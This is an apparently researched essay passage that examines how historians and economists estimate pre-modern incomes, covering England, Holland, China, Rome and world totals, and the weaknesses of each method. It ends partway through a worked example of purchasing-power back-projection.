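Small changes in the elasticities have large effects on the estimates. Suppose wages rise by 50% and prices stay the same. Estimated food demand rises by 18% if the income elasticity is 0.4 (1.5^0.4 = 1.18), but by 28% if it is 0.6. If the non-farm share also rises from 25% to 35%, estimated GDP per head, which is calculated without any production records, rises by 36% with the lower elasticity and by 47% with the higher one.

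Using the urban share of the population to measure non-farm work also leaves out the many villagers who spun, wove and carried goods for a living. If rural industry grows while the urban share stays the same, the method misses the growth.

According to van Zanden and Bolt, the indirect method also misses growth for a more general reason. It typically uses only three to five historical series, keeps the same demand function for centuries and leaves out new products and industries. Alessandro Nuvolari and Mattia Ricci applied it to England and found growth of 50% between 1250 and 1820, or 0.07% a year, compared with 0.16% a year using the output method.

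We cannot infer the size of the bias elsewhere from England alone, especially since its economy changed more than most. For China between 1738 and 1850, a team led by Yi Xu found that the two methods gave fairly similar results. But there is direct evidence of a problem in Italy. Van Zanden and Emanuele Felice used evidence from the time to compare incomes in Tuscany, England and Holland in 1427, and found that Tuscany was much poorer relative to the other two than the Italian series implies. That series starts from a nineteenth-century income level and works backwards, so underestimating Italian growth would produce this error.

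The bias matters for the whole of Europe. In *The First Update of the Maddison Project*, Bolt and van Zanden (2013) raised the estimate of average income in Western Europe in 1500 from Maddison's 771 dollars to perhaps 1,200 or more. Maddison's figure for 1820 was 1,204 dollars, so unless that is also raised, there was almost no growth over the three centuries. In their revised figures, growth between 1300 and 1800 was concentrated around the North Sea. Incomes in England and Holland rose from about 900 dollars to 2,100 and 2,600 respectively, while Spain was no richer in 1800 than in 1300 and northern Italy became poorer. Some of that contrast is probably real, because English and Dutch wages also stayed high while wages in Italy and Spain fell. But England and Holland are also the countries with output estimates, and an indirect series for Spain or Italy would tend to understate growth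 there.

### Why English wages and English output disagree

England hardly progressed for centuries when measured by the wages of day labourers. In Clark's series for unskilled building workers, real wages rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440, as plague made labour scarce, then lost nearly all of that gain by the early seventeenth century. In his figures for farm labourers, the standard of living did not return to its fifteenth-century level until the late nineteenth century. Clark also estimated GDP from the income side, by adding land rents and capital earnings to wages, and again found no long-run growth before the Industrial Revolution.

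To reconcile these wages with their own estimates of rising output, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2011) suggest in a later version of their paper that the surviving late medieval wages may not be representative, or that people may have worked a different number of days.

To estimate annual income from a daily wage, researchers multiply it by the number of days worked. Most have used 250 days for every century, which is roughly a modern working year. The historian John Hatcher objected that this would have made medieval day labourers better off than many people who held land. The scarce direct evidence suggests that the working year changed a lot. Ian Blanchard found medieval working years as short as 165 days, and Hans-Joachim Voth found about 330 during the Industrial Revolution. A worker whose daily wage never changed would have earned twice as much in the second case, but an estimate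 that assumes 250 days throughout would show no growth.

The indirect method has the same weakness wherever estimators substitute daily wages for income. If the daily wage doubles and people respond by working half as many days, their annual income stays the same, but the formula with an income elasticity of 0.5 gives a 41% rise in food consumption.

Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided the problem by collecting 6,800 payments to English workers hired by the year. These workers usually received food and lodging as well as cash, so Humphries and Weisdorf had to put a value on these benefits. They used the cost of a fixed basket of goods containing 2,500 calories a day plus clothing, light, fuel and rent. They then divided total pay by the cost of the same basket.

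Their results differ from Clark's in both periods. Workers gained much less from the Black Death, and incomes began a long rise in the late sixteenth century. Dividing annual incomes by Clark's daily wages gives the number of days a day labourer had to work to earn as much as somebody hired by the year. This number rises from under 150 in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution.

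The fixed basket accounts for part of this result. Real income in the series equals (cash + basket) ÷ basket, or 1 + cash ÷ basket. Before the Black Death, cash made up less than a fifth of total pay, so the fixed basket made up more than four-fifths of measured income. If cash pay rises from a quarter of a basket to a whole basket, it quadruples in real terms, but measured income rises by only 60%, from 1.25 baskets to 2. If employers also gave better food when labour was scarce, the true gain was larger.

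Humphries and Weisdorf tested this by using a cheaper basket for periods when cash pay was low, which made both medieval workers' gains after the plague and the later take-off look larger. They also compared the basket's cost with scattered records of grain allowances and payments for board, and the figures were mostly close. They assumed that day labourers and annual workers earned about the same over a year, but allowing day labourers a premium of up to 25% after the plague made little difference to the trend. The late sixteenth-century starting date for growth therefore seems fairly robust, but the size of the medieval boom is less certain.

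### Separating productivity from scarcity of people

In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021, final version 2025), Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson ask when England became more productive. They rearrange the Malthusian wage equation from the first section, w = α − βp, into α = w + βp, which lets them calculate productivity (α) from wages (w), population (p) and β.

The estimate of β comes from the Black Death, which cut the population for reasons unrelated to wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives β = 0.70, so halving the population raises wages by about 62%. The comparison skips the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their pre-plague level.

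By 1630 English wages and population had both returned almost exactly to their 1300 levels. If the equation holds, productivity was also the same as in 1300. After 1630 population and wages rose together, which under the equation is possible only if productivity grew. In their main model, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate no productivity growth before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

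The estimated starting date has a wide margin of error. Even in the simplest version of the model, the probability that growth began before the English Civil War, which started in 1642, is only about 60%. Using Humphries and Weisdorf's varying working year does not change the most likely date, but it raises the growth rates to 3% and 6% a decade.

How sharply growth accelerated around 1800 depends much more on the model. Coal and steam engines made land less important, because people needed less of it for firewood and feeding draught animals. In their main model, Bouscasse and colleagues let land's importance decline after 1760, and productivity growth becomes two and a half times as fast. If they hold land's importance constant, productivity growth rises fivefold, from 3% a decade before 1810 to 16% afterwards. Both versions use the same wage and population figures but differ in how much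 of the extra output the researchers count as productivity.

Clark also estimated that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues trace part of the difference between his estimates and theirs to an error in his 2010 series, which created a false drop of about a fifth between the 1540s and 1550s. They also could not use Clark's population figures for the years before 1540, because he had constructed them using assumptions about productivity. They instead used the population trend from an earlier step in his calculation, which was taken directly from village and manor records.

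The studies give very different dates for the start of sustained growth in England:

| Study | What it measures | When sustained growth began |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | Real wages of day labourers | Nineteenth century |
| Broadberry and colleagues | Output per head | Upward trend from 1270, with continued growth after about 1650 |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | Annual incomes of unskilled workers | Late sixteenth century |
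| Bouscasse and colleagues | Productivity | About 1600 |

Some of these findings are compatible because they measure different things. After the Black Death, each survivor had more land to work with, so output per head could rise without any improvement in productivity. But England's population around 1630 was about the same as in 1300, and Broadberry and colleagues estimate that income per head was still above its level before the plague. If productivity had not improved, something else must explain the extra income, such as more capital or longer working hours. Longer hours do not explain it by Humphries and Weisdorf's estimates, in which the working year had only just returned to its earlier length.

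The evidence that growth began around 1600 is stronger than the evidence that it began around 1800. In three of the four studies, growth is under way by the second half of the seventeenth century, and the fourth relies on the assumption that the length of the working year was constant. The studies are not fully independent, however, because Bouscasse and colleagues also use Clark's daily wages.

### Slow growth or temporary booms

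The sociologist Jack Goldstone has argued that Europe had no sustained growth before 1800. In his view, a society might flourish for several decades and then stagnate, a pattern he calls an "efflorescence". His main example is Holland. As quoted by van Zanden and Bolt, he pointed out that Dutch income per head was only 4.4% higher in 1800–07 than in the 1590s.

Van Zanden and Bas van Leeuwen, who built the Dutch series, had interpreted the same figures as showing steady growth of about 0.2% a year from 1348 to 1807, which would multiply income by 2.5. Goldstone's comparison gives 0.02% a year.

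Van Zanden and Bolt object to Goldstone's choice of dates. Every figure in the series contains measurement error, and anyone who compares a peak with a later trough will find a cycle. They prefer to fit a trend line through all the years. Nobody should trust single years, they add, since the Dutch series has income falling by 15.6% in 1546 and rising by 24.2% in 1547. These are their trend rates for income per head:

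| Country | Period | Growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Holland | 1353–1572 | 0.23 |
| Holland | 1573–1648 | 0.21 |
| Holland | 1649–1807 | 0.17 |
| England | 1270–1348 | 0.11 |
| England | 1353–1663 | 0.02 |
| England/Britain | 1664–1707 | 0.79 |
| Britain | 1708–1822 | 0.32 |

Every rate is positive, and van Zanden and Bolt conclude that the evidence rules out Goldstone's cycles. But growth rates within each period leave out any jumps between periods. Their published equations also give the height of each line, so the jumps can be calculated for Holland. Income per head rises about 15% between the end of the first line and the start of the second, then falls about 17% between the end of the second and the start of the third. A sudden gain in the 1570s that disappears by about 1650 looks a lot like one of Goldstone's booms, on top of slow growth.

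England fits steady growth even less well. Its trend rises only about 5% from 1353 to 1663, then about 40% in the next 44 years. The equations also imply a jump of roughly a third across the Black Death. Van Zanden and Bolt describe growth in both countries after 1348 as "consistent and persistent", but their own estimates for England show little growth until 1663 and rapid growth afterwards.

Goldstone's account doesn't easily explain why neither country returned to its medieval income after its boom. Booms that can last for centuries are also hard to distinguish from a trend. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that England's population needed between 116 and 354 years to regain half of what it had lost in a plague, depending on whether the working year varied. With such a slow response, a modest improvement in productivity could keep incomes high for several hundred years before population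 growth eroded the gain. The Dutch series is only about 460 years long, so one such episode could fill most of it.

Averages over several centuries are safer for fitting a growth curve than the turning points. Some researchers do use the yearly figures. *British business cycles, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), for example, finds that farming caused most fluctuations until about 1730. A bad harvest is large enough to show up in an imperfect series, but a change in trend growth from 0.1% to 0.2% a year is much harder to detect.

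### China from grain and population

China matters more than England for any world total, but its records are much less suited to measuring output. The most ambitious series, by Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li (2018), covers 980 to 1850 and shows income per head falling by 40% between 1020 and 1850.

Maddison estimated that income rose from 466 dollars in the year 1000 to 600 in 1300, and then stayed there. If income was 600 dollars in 1850 and had fallen by 40% since 1020, it must have been about 1,000 dollars in 1020, more than twice Maddison's figure. The two reconstructions therefore differ in the direction of change as well as its size.

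The economic historian Peter Solar worked out what evidence lies behind each part of the 2018 series. Van Zanden and Bolt reprint the results, which use the sectors' weights in 1840:

| Evidence | Share of GDP it determines, % |
|---|---|
| Grain output | 74.6 |
| Population, adjusted for urbanisation | 8.5 |
| Population | 7.3 |
| Government spending | 6.5 |
| Salt output | 2.7 |
| Iron and copper output | 0.5 |

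Estimated grain output also determines the figures for cash crops, livestock and much of commerce. The weights stay the same for nearly nine centuries, and silk, tea, printing and shipping have no series of their own. A 20% error in grain output would shift measured GDP by about 15%. Because grain farming was probably among the least dynamic parts of the economy, van Zanden and Bolt suspect that the series understates growth or exaggerates the decline.

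Deng and O'Brien (2016), in *China's GDP Per Capita from the Han Dynasty to Communist Times*, reject such estimates altogether. They argue that imperial officials recorded taxed land and taxed people but never collected national statistics on harvests or yields. They wrote before the 2018 series appeared and mainly criticised Maddison and the economist Dwight Perkins, whose 1969 study of Chinese farming Maddison used.

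Perkins filled the gap by assuming that each person had 572 catties (286 kilograms) of unhusked grain a year, and multiplied this ration by population to estimate total grain output. This method holds output per head constant whatever happened on the farms, and Maddison cited the result as evidence that income was constant. Perkins thought the true ration could lie anywhere between 400 and 700 catties, so output per head could have risen by as much as 75% or fallen by as much as 43%. Total output is also uncertain because published estimates of China's population in 1600 range from 56 to 160 million.

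Deng and O'Brien also cite evidence of progress that a constant ration leaves out. Farmers in the south began to grow two rice crops a year, and rice yields in the lower Yangzi region at least doubled between the Song dynasty (960–1279) and 1850. This is good evidence that total output grew, but much weaker evidence that income per head did. On Maddison's figures, China's population grew sevenfold between 1000 and 1850, so higher yields may simply have fed more people. Their other main objection is to using modern dollars for the distant past, which a later section covers.

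Income per head varies in the 2018 series, so the series does not repeat Perkins's assumption. But the lack of harvest statistics is a problem for any estimate of grain output, which determines three-quarters of the total here. The series is better supported for the last two centuries of the empire. Xu's team used more kinds of records and more balanced weights for 1661 to 1933, and Bolt and van Zanden note that both teams find a decline of about a third in the eighteenth century, followed by near stability. No comparable check exists for the Song dynasty, when the series peaks.

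Deng and O'Brien are right that these figures cannot establish small differences between China and Europe. Their conclusion that national income estimates are probably not viable for imperial China is hard to dispute for the eleventh century, but it seems too strong for the eighteenth, for which two reconstructions agree.

### How to check a series

The first things to check in a series are the number of historical records behind it and the weight of each. Van Zanden and Bolt recommend that every new study include a table like Solar's. If one record determines most of the total, its reliability matters more than anything else in the study.

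Some estimates assume that output in certain sectors grows with population. The English reconstruction does this before 1700 for housing and domestic service, which make up 47% of the service sector. In the Chinese reconstruction, population determines nearly 16% of GDP, partly with an adjustment for towns. Output per head in such sectors stays constant unless the estimator adjusts it, which pulls measured growth per head towards zero. Published error margins usually cover uncertainty about the size of the population, but not about how well population measures the output of, for example, textiles.

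A series based on daily wages depends on how many days a year the estimator assumed people worked, so that number is worth checking. Recalculating the result with 165 days for the Middle Ages and 330 for the Industrial Revolution shows roughly how much the assumption matters. Moving the first and last dates by a few decades is another useful check, because a trend that changes greatly when the comparison starts in 1650 instead of 1590 is not a safe basis for a forecast.

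Estimates of food supply can be used to test whether a population estimate is plausible. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that medieval England needed about 1,500 calories per person per day from its main crops and livestock, with gardens, poultry, fish and wild foods supplying another 500. By their figures, farms could not have supported many more people than their estimate of 4.7 million for the 1300s. Postan had suggested at least 6 million. The test depends on the accuracy of its inputs, such as the area of ploughed land. If medieval farmers ploughed more than Broadberry and colleagues allow, England could have fed more people.

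Other evidence can show whether a trend is plausible. Median wealth at death in five English counties roughly doubled between 1550 and 1750, from £11.31 to £22.35 in constant prices. The share of people living in towns of at least 10,000 rose from 4% in 1300 to 13% in 1700. Neither measures income, but both are hard to reconcile with four centuries of stagnation.

A final check is to compare the estimated level with that of a country today. Jerven (2012) points out in *An unlevel playing field* that recent estimates, taken at face value, make the average medieval European at least five times better off than the average Congolese. Maddison's data put income per head in Congo (Kinshasa) in 2001 at 207 dollars, about half of what Maddison considered enough to keep a population alive.

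## Filling the gaps: ancient incomes and the world total

For most places before 1800, no known records can support an output estimate or even a long wage series. A world series needs figures for those places anyway, so estimators impute them. The Roman Empire is one of the better cases, and it matters because it held about a fifth of the world's people, even on Maddison's low count of 44 million inhabitants (Milanovic 2017, *Income level and income inequality in the Euro-Mediterranean region, c. 14–700*).

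### Roman income from wheat

The Maddison Project takes its Roman figures from Scheidel and Friesen (2009), in *The Size of the Economy and the Distribution of Income*, who describe their own work as "controlled conjecture". They had little to go on. These are the main wheat prices and the only three sources from which they could calculate unskilled wages in wheat:

| Evidence | Place and date | Value |
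|---|---|---|
| Wheat price, sesterces per modius (about 6.55 kg) | City of Rome, 64 CE | 3 |
| | Sicily, 70s BCE | 2 to 3.5 |
| | Pompeii, first century CE | 3, perhaps also 7.5 |
| | Antioch in Pisidia, 90s CE | 2, 2.25 and 4 |
| | Egypt, about 50–150 CE | 1.75 to 2 |
| Unskilled wage, kg of wheat a day | Papyri, about 50–150 CE | 3.7 |
| | Papyri, about 250 CE | 3.8 |
| | Diocletian's price edict, 301 CE | 3.6 |

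The price for the city of Rome comes from the historian Tacitus, who reports that Nero lowered the price of wheat to 3 sesterces after the great fire. Nobody knows how that compared with the normal price. Three of the four earlier estimates of Roman income nevertheless used roughly this price for the whole empire, and the fourth used the Egyptian price. The four estimates ranged from 166 to 380 sesterces per head, or from 491 to 843 kg of wheat.

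Scheidel and Friesen avoided choosing a price at the start by working in wheat. Their central estimate takes four steps:

1. The cheapest basket of food, clothing, fuel and shelter that would keep a person alive cost the equivalent of 335 kg of wheat a year in Egypt. Taxes and investment bring this to 390 kg.
2. They assume that rural labourers' families lived 30% above the lower figure, on 436 kg per person.
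3. In six later economies, from Byzantium around 1000 to China in 1880, such families typically had 64% of the average income. Dividing 436 by 0.64 gives 681 kg.
4. They treat 390 kg as equal to Maddison's subsistence floor of 400 dollars. Average income is then 680 ÷ 390 × 400, or about 700 dollars of 1990.

This calculation does not use the Roman wages in the table, because the 30% in the second step is an assumption. Scheidel and Friesen use the wages in a separate estimate. If a labourer earned 3.7 kg a day for 225 to 250 days a year, and 40% of the population worked, wages came to 333 to 370 kg per person. Dividing that by the same 64% ratio would give an average income of only 520 to 578 kg, or roughly 530 to 590 dollars. The ratio is also uncertain, since it ranged from 50% to 76% in the six economies. Using that range would put the central estimate anywhere between 574 and 872 kg.

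Their other methods give 620 kg from expenditure and 489 to 604 kg from income, though they regard the income estimate as a minimum because it leaves out craftsmen, merchants and other middling groups. They conclude that the empire's total output is very unlikely to differ from their figure by more than 20%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three methods draw on evidence from other societies. The expenditure estimate, for example, relies on a ratio of food to grain spending that an earlier author supported with data from 1950s India. The wage in Diocletian's edict matches the others, but Scheidel and Friesen reject the edict as a guide to the cost of subsistence because its controlled prices make survival implausibly cheap.

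The dollar figure is even less certain than the wheat figure. Scheidel and Friesen estimated that average Roman income was about 1.7 times bare subsistence. That is 610 dollars if subsistence was worth 350 dollars, and about 1,220 if it was worth 700. As a check, they compared Roman income in wheat with English income in 1688, which Maddison put at 1,411 dollars, and got about 620 dollars for Rome.

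Bolt and van Zanden took 600 to 800 dollars as the plausible range and gave Italy 800, the more urban east 700, and recently conquered areas such as France and Spain 600. The gap between Italy and France in the database therefore reflects a judgement about which provinces were richer. Asterisk points out that the database also lists Scheidel and Friesen's income estimate under the year 1, although it was for the mid-second century.

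Other scholars have put Roman income as high as 1,000 dollars. Scheidel later argued in *Roman economic performance and inequality* (2022) that Bayesian modelling improves on the earlier estimates. Such a model can carry the uncertainty in each input through to the result, but with so few Roman prices to work from, the answer will still depend heavily on the modeller's starting assumptions.

If an empire has a fifth of the world's people, raising its estimated income per person from 600 to 800 dollars raises the world average by about 40 dollars. In Maddison's final figures, the world average changes by only 14 dollars between the years 1 and 1000.

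### The subsistence floor and assumed growth rates

Maddison had much less evidence outside the Roman Empire, and he was open about how he filled the gaps. For the Americas and the territory of the former USSR, he assumed "more or less subsistence levels of income" throughout the first millennium. He assigned Canada, Australia and New Zealand incomes of 400 dollars in 1500, 1600 and 1700. In *Contours of the World Economy*, the 2007 book that revised these estimates, 26 of the 27 incomes for the year 1000 lie between 400 and 450 dollars.

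For early modern Europe he often assumed a growth rate instead and projected incomes back from 1820. In his estimates, Austria, Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland all grow by 0.17% a year between 1500 and 1820. At that rate income rises by 72% over the period, so an income of 1,000 dollars in 1820 implies 581 dollars in 1500. A rate of 0.10% would imply 726 dollars. For Britain he applied Crafts and Harley's growth rate for 1700–1801 to the two centuries before 1700, although that rate covers part of the Industrial Revolution.

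These rates resemble an older rule of thumb. According to De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (1998), Maddison had previously favoured growth of 0.2% for Western Europe, a figure he attributed to the economist Simon Kuznets, 0.1% for Eastern Europe and Latin America, and zero for Asia and Africa. Five countries with the same assumed rate reflect a single guess, so a researcher who enters them in a regression as five observations will get a falsely precise answer.

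The floor has a larger effect on the world trend than any of these rates. By 1820, when better evidence becomes available, most societies had incomes well above 400 dollars, so if they all started near 400, they must have grown. A floor of 700 dollars would leave no growth in the world average between the year 1 and 1820.

Other economists have also assumed that early societies were about equally poor. Wilson (2014), in *Quantifying Roman Economic Performance by Means of Proxies*, criticises Robert Lucas for relying on the fact that Herodotus and Marco Polo did not mention massive income gaps between the societies they described, and adds that Adam Smith did mention such a gap.

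### Clark's charge and the defenders' reply

In a 2009 review of *Contours of the World Economy 1-2030 AD*, Gregory Clark called Maddison's estimates for the years before 1820 "fictions". He objected that Maddison never explained the 400-dollar floor and that several kinds of evidence contradict it.

Clark first converted the floor of 400 dollars a year into food. White bread cost 1.55 dollars a kilogram in the United States in 1990, so 400 dollars would buy roughly 0.7 kg a day. Clark puts that at about 1,500 calories, with nothing left for clothes, fuel or shelter. Modern hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators eat a median of 2,340 calories a day, many of them from meat. Clark gets almost the same amount of bread per dollar using British prices in 1820. Yet Scheidel and Friesen equate 400 dollars with 390 kg of wheat, more than a kilogram a day. Milling and baking account for some of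 the difference, but 400 dollars does not correspond to a fixed amount of food.

Wages provide better evidence. Clark calculates that an income of 400 dollars per head implies an unskilled wage of 1.55 kg of bread a day, assuming 300 working days a year. English labourers earned the equivalent of 7 kg in 1209 and 9 kg in the 1440s. The working year may have been much shorter than 300 days, but even at 165 days the labourer of 1209 would have earned about two and a half times what the floor implies. This is strong evidence about England but little evidence about places where nobody recorded wages, which is where Maddison mostly used the floor.

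Clark's third argument concerns height. Men in the societies Clark surveyed from the year 1000 and earlier had a median height of 166 cm, compared with 168 cm in England around 1820, when Maddison put British income above 1,700 dollars. De Long's check on early poverty used a height of 63 inches (160 cm). *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, by the ancient historian at Book and Sword, disputes that number and gives 165–170 cm as the consensus for premodern Europe and the Mediterranean. If that is right, skeletons do not support De Long's picture of stunted populations. They do not establish Clark's higher incomes either, because the small difference between early heights and those in England around 1820 may mean that height is a poor guide to income.

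Maddison's colleagues answer that he deliberately published weak numbers, expecting other scholars to prove him wrong. Bolt and van Zanden call this strategy highly successful, and by 2013 they had to modify every figure before 1600. Some revisions supported Clark's position. New series for England and Holland replaced Maddison's, and the estimate for Western Europe in 1500 rose by more than half. In Asia, the new research mostly supported Maddison. In one reconstruction, Japanese income rises from 400 dollars in 720 to almost 700 in 1850, and Bolt and van Zanden kept his estimate of 600 dollars for China in 1820.

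Clark therefore goes too far in calling the early numbers "all worthless", but the problem he identified also affects estimates for later periods. Bolt and van Zanden compare two reconstructions of African incomes between 1870 and 1950. In one, income in Sierra Leone falls from 1,600 to 646 dollars, while in the other it rises from 348 to 556.

They decided against publishing margins of error, because such margins look objective but rest on subjective guesses. Instead they labeled each figure as an official estimate, a historical estimate made with similar methods and a broad range of data, an estimate from indirect proxies, or a "guestimate". These labels are useful as long as people who copy the figures also copy the labels.

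Elise Brezis, reviewing Maddison in 2001, asked whether a first guess would influence every later attempt to correct it. To some extent it has, since the Maddison Project keeps his figures wherever it has nothing better, and its figure of 800 dollars for Roman Italy is his. The Roman estimate in dollars also depends on his income floor. Book and Sword describes a similar loop, in which ancient historians adjust their models to what economists consider reasonable and economists then cite the historians.

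The revisions have also had little effect on the world total. Roodman notes that the Maddison Project updated its estimates for Western Europe without producing new global totals, so he kept Maddison's final figures from 2010 as the basis for his world series.

### How to assemble a world total

World output is the sum of each region's population multiplied by its income per head. Calculating it from the Maddison Project's regional data gives misleading results because the set of regions it covers changes over time. The background note to What We Owe the Future added up the regions and found a sharp rise in average income around 1250, followed by a slow decline until about 1700, neither of which seems to have happened. Suppose a data set covers 100 million people with incomes of 600 dollars each, and then expands to include a region of 50 million people with 900 dollars each. The average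 rises to 700 dollars although nobody has become richer.

De Long avoided regional incomes altogether by inferring income from population growth. As a formula, the rule is:

income per head = 340 + 1,165 × population growth in % a year

The constant of 340 dollars is De Long's income estimate for one million BCE, when population growth was practically zero. Population growth is an average over three neighbouring periods. For the year 1000 these are 900–1000, 1000–1100 and 1100–1200, when population grew by 0.09%, 0.19% and 0.12% a year. The average is 0.132%, which gives an income of 494 dollars. De Long also published a version that adjusts for new kinds of goods, but the figures here omit this adjustment.

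Roodman used Maddison's incomes for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, with some newer estimates for Western Europe, and the 400-dollar floor for 10,000 BCE and earlier. Between those dates he assumed that the logarithm of income rose in proportion to the logarithm of population. From 10,000 BCE to the year 1, population grew from 4 million to 170 million and income from 400 to 467 dollars. By 1000 BCE population had reached 50 million, which is 67% of the way from 4 million to 170 million on a logarithmic scale. Income in 1000 BCE is therefore 67% of the way from 400 to 467 dollars on the same scale, or about 444 dollars.

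De Long's and Maddison's world averages disagree about when incomes grew:

| Year | De Long, dollars of 1990 | Maddison (2010), dollars of 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 404 | 467 |
| 1000 | 494 | 453 |
| 1500 | 512 | 566 |
| Change, 1–1000 | +22% | −3% |
| Change, 1000–1500 | +4% | +25% |

Over the full 1,500 years, incomes rise by fairly similar amounts in the two series, 27% in De Long's and 21% in Maddison's. But the timing of the rise matters more than its size for judging whether growth accelerated. If both series are multiplied by the same population estimates, world output grows about 1.6 times as fast after 1000 as before on De Long's figures and 3.4 times as fast on Maddison's, so the choice of income series more than doubles the apparent acceleration.

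The methods differ most clearly in the fourteenth century. World population fell slightly between 1300 and 1400, and European incomes are thought to have risen after the Black Death. Average income falls from 551 to 541 dollars in Roodman's series, where income follows the level of population, but rises from 331 to 476 dollars in De Long's, where income follows population growth. Roodman acknowledges that his method may miss short-term Malthusian effects like this.

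De Long's method also produces the odd result that the world was richer in 800 BCE, at 530 dollars, than in 1600 CE, at 524. The earlier figure reflects rapid population growth between 1000 and 400 BCE in Kremer's series, and Garfinkel could trace that part of the series only to a single speculative paragraph.

Roodman also objects that De Long estimated the relationship between income and population growth from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when economies were escaping the Malthusian trap, then applied it to millennia when they were still in it. Some of the modern data points in that regression were imputed. The background note to What We Owe the Future still prefers De Long's estimates, partly because Maddison assumes most of the answer by treating income as nearly constant before 1500. But De Long's formula also assumes an answer, though a different one.

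### Why derived figures cannot confirm each other

An income series calculated from population contains no separate evidence about growth. Between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, Roodman's method adds about 0.04% to income per person for every 1% added to population, so output grows about 1.04 times as fast as population. A curve that fits the population figures will therefore fit the output figures almost equally well, and the second fit is not additional evidence for the curve.

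The problem is worse with De Long's formula, because it links income to the rate of population growth. If the population estimates accelerate, estimated income rises and estimated output accelerates even more. If richer periods in the resulting series have faster population growth, that pattern comes from the formula and is not independent evidence of a relationship.

Interpolation also makes a data set look larger than it is. Guido Alfani and Cormac Ó Gráda, as quoted by Book and Sword, filled every gap in a set of population estimates by assuming exponential growth between observations, and called this standard procedure. If a researcher has estimates for 1000 and 1500 and fills in each century between them this way, one growth rate becomes five identical ones. If the researcher then runs a regression as though the five rates were independent, the standard error will be less than half as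 large as it should be (smaller by a factor of √5).

Roodman's reason for leaving out HYDE's interpolated population figures applies equally to the incomes in his own series. Before 1500, only the values for 1 and 1000 come from Maddison's world table, and everything earlier depends on the assumed floor and the interpolation rule. The population figures for the intermediate dates can still provide some information where they rest on evidence. Roodman also reran his model with De Long's incomes to see how much the choice of income series mattered.

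### Machine learning

Newer methods fill gaps with evidence that older series did not use. Koch, Stojkoski and Hidalgo (2024), in *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning*, used Wikipedia biographies of 562,962 notable people. Rich places tend to attract talented people and make them famous, so the number of painters who died in a city in 1600, for example, may be a clue to its income.

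They counted births, deaths and migration by occupation for each place and period, and trained a regression model on 1,336 existing income figures. The national figures came from the Maddison Project, and the regional ones from historical studies and, for 2000, official statistics. The model produced 4,364 new estimates for countries and regions of Europe and North America between 1300 and 2000. To test it, they repeatedly withheld a fifth of the countries and predicted their incomes from the rest. The full model explained 90.1% of the variation, and its typical error was 22.6% of average income.

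A simple baseline using only a place's broad region and earlier income already explained 86.2%, with an error of 29%, so the biographies added less than those results suggest. They did improve the estimates of income levels. For growth rates, the more important test for long-run growth models, Koch and colleagues found no significant improvement over the baseline, possibly because they had only 455 growth observations.

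The biographies are independent evidence about which places were richer, but the predicted income levels depend on the existing estimates used to train the model. Koch and colleagues call their data "estimates of estimates". If every income in the training data were 20% too low, the predictions would also be about 20% too low, but the model would score as highly on the withheld countries. Similarly, if indirect estimates understate growth in southern Europe, the model's predictions will understate it too.

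Koch and colleagues also compared their results with outside evidence, including urbanisation, body height and church building. The correlation with urbanisation is the least convincing, since some of the early training estimates were derived partly from urban shares. Church building in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries is a better test.

The method cannot yet fill the largest gaps in the world total. Europe and North America had about 19% of the world's population in 1820, but 78% of the notable people in Wikipedia born between 1100 and 1900 lived there. Koch and colleagues therefore made no estimates for Asia, Africa or South America, or for any date before 1300.

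Researchers also impute incomes for recent decades. *Downscaled gridded global dataset for gross domestic product (GDP) per capita PPP* (2025) fills missing years between 1990 and 2022 by finding the seven countries whose incomes best match the available data and using the nearest of them. This works reasonably well when the matching country has official statistics, but in estimates for the year 1000, the figure borrowed from another country is usually a guess too.

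### How to trace a point in a world series

A reader can usually find out within an hour or so what lies behind a point on a long-run chart:

1. Find which data set covers that date, since a single line such as Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) can join several.
2. Look up the original study for the country. Bolt and van Zanden require anyone who charts their data to cite the original papers, so the documentation should name it.
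3. Check whether the database marks the figure as a guess or a proxy estimate.
4. Look for signs of imputation, such as incomes of exactly 400 dollars, values that repeat for centuries, or neighbouring countries with identical growth rates.
5. In the study itself, find the records from that time and place, and note which ratios or growth rates come from somewhere else.
6. Trace the population figure separately, and check whether the estimator used it to calculate income.
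7. Remove every imputed or interpolated point and count what is left.

The 2023 Maddison release puts Egypt's GDP per person in the year 1 at 1,116 dollars in 2011 prices. This is equivalent to the 700 dollars in 1990 prices that Bolt and van Zanden assigned to the eastern provinces. Their figure is based on Scheidel and Friesen's estimate of 680 kg of wheat per person for the whole Roman Empire in the mid-second century, a subsistence basket priced mainly from Egyptian papyri, an assumed 30% margin above subsistence, and a ratio from six economies, the earliest from around the year 1000.

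## Converting incomes into common units across countries and centuries

Expressing Roman Egypt's income as $1,116 in 2011 dollars requires converting between countries and between dates, and each conversion depends on a choice of prices. That choice can more than double one country's estimated income relative to another's.

### How back-projection works

Market exchange rates are a poor guide to living costs, because they mainly reflect the prices of goods that cross borders. Housing, haircuts and local transport are usually cheaper in poor countries, so converting incomes at the exchange rate makes those countries look poorer than they are. PPP conversion takes these prices into account. Back-projection then extends the converted incomes into the past by undoing each country's measured growth, one year at a time:

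income last year = income this year ÷ (1 + this year's growth rate)

In the invented example below, people buy only grain and cloth. Country A uses dollars and country B uses crowns.

| Per person | A, 1850 | B, 1850 | A, 1990 | B, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks of grain | 10 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Bolts of cloth | 10 | 2 | 80 | 30 |
| Price of a sack of grain | $0.10 | 1 crown | $1 | 10 crowns |
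| Price of a bolt of cloth | $0.40 | 4 crowns | $1 | 10 crowns |
| Income | $5 | 16 crowns | $100 | 500 crowns |

Back-projecting from 1990 takes three steps:

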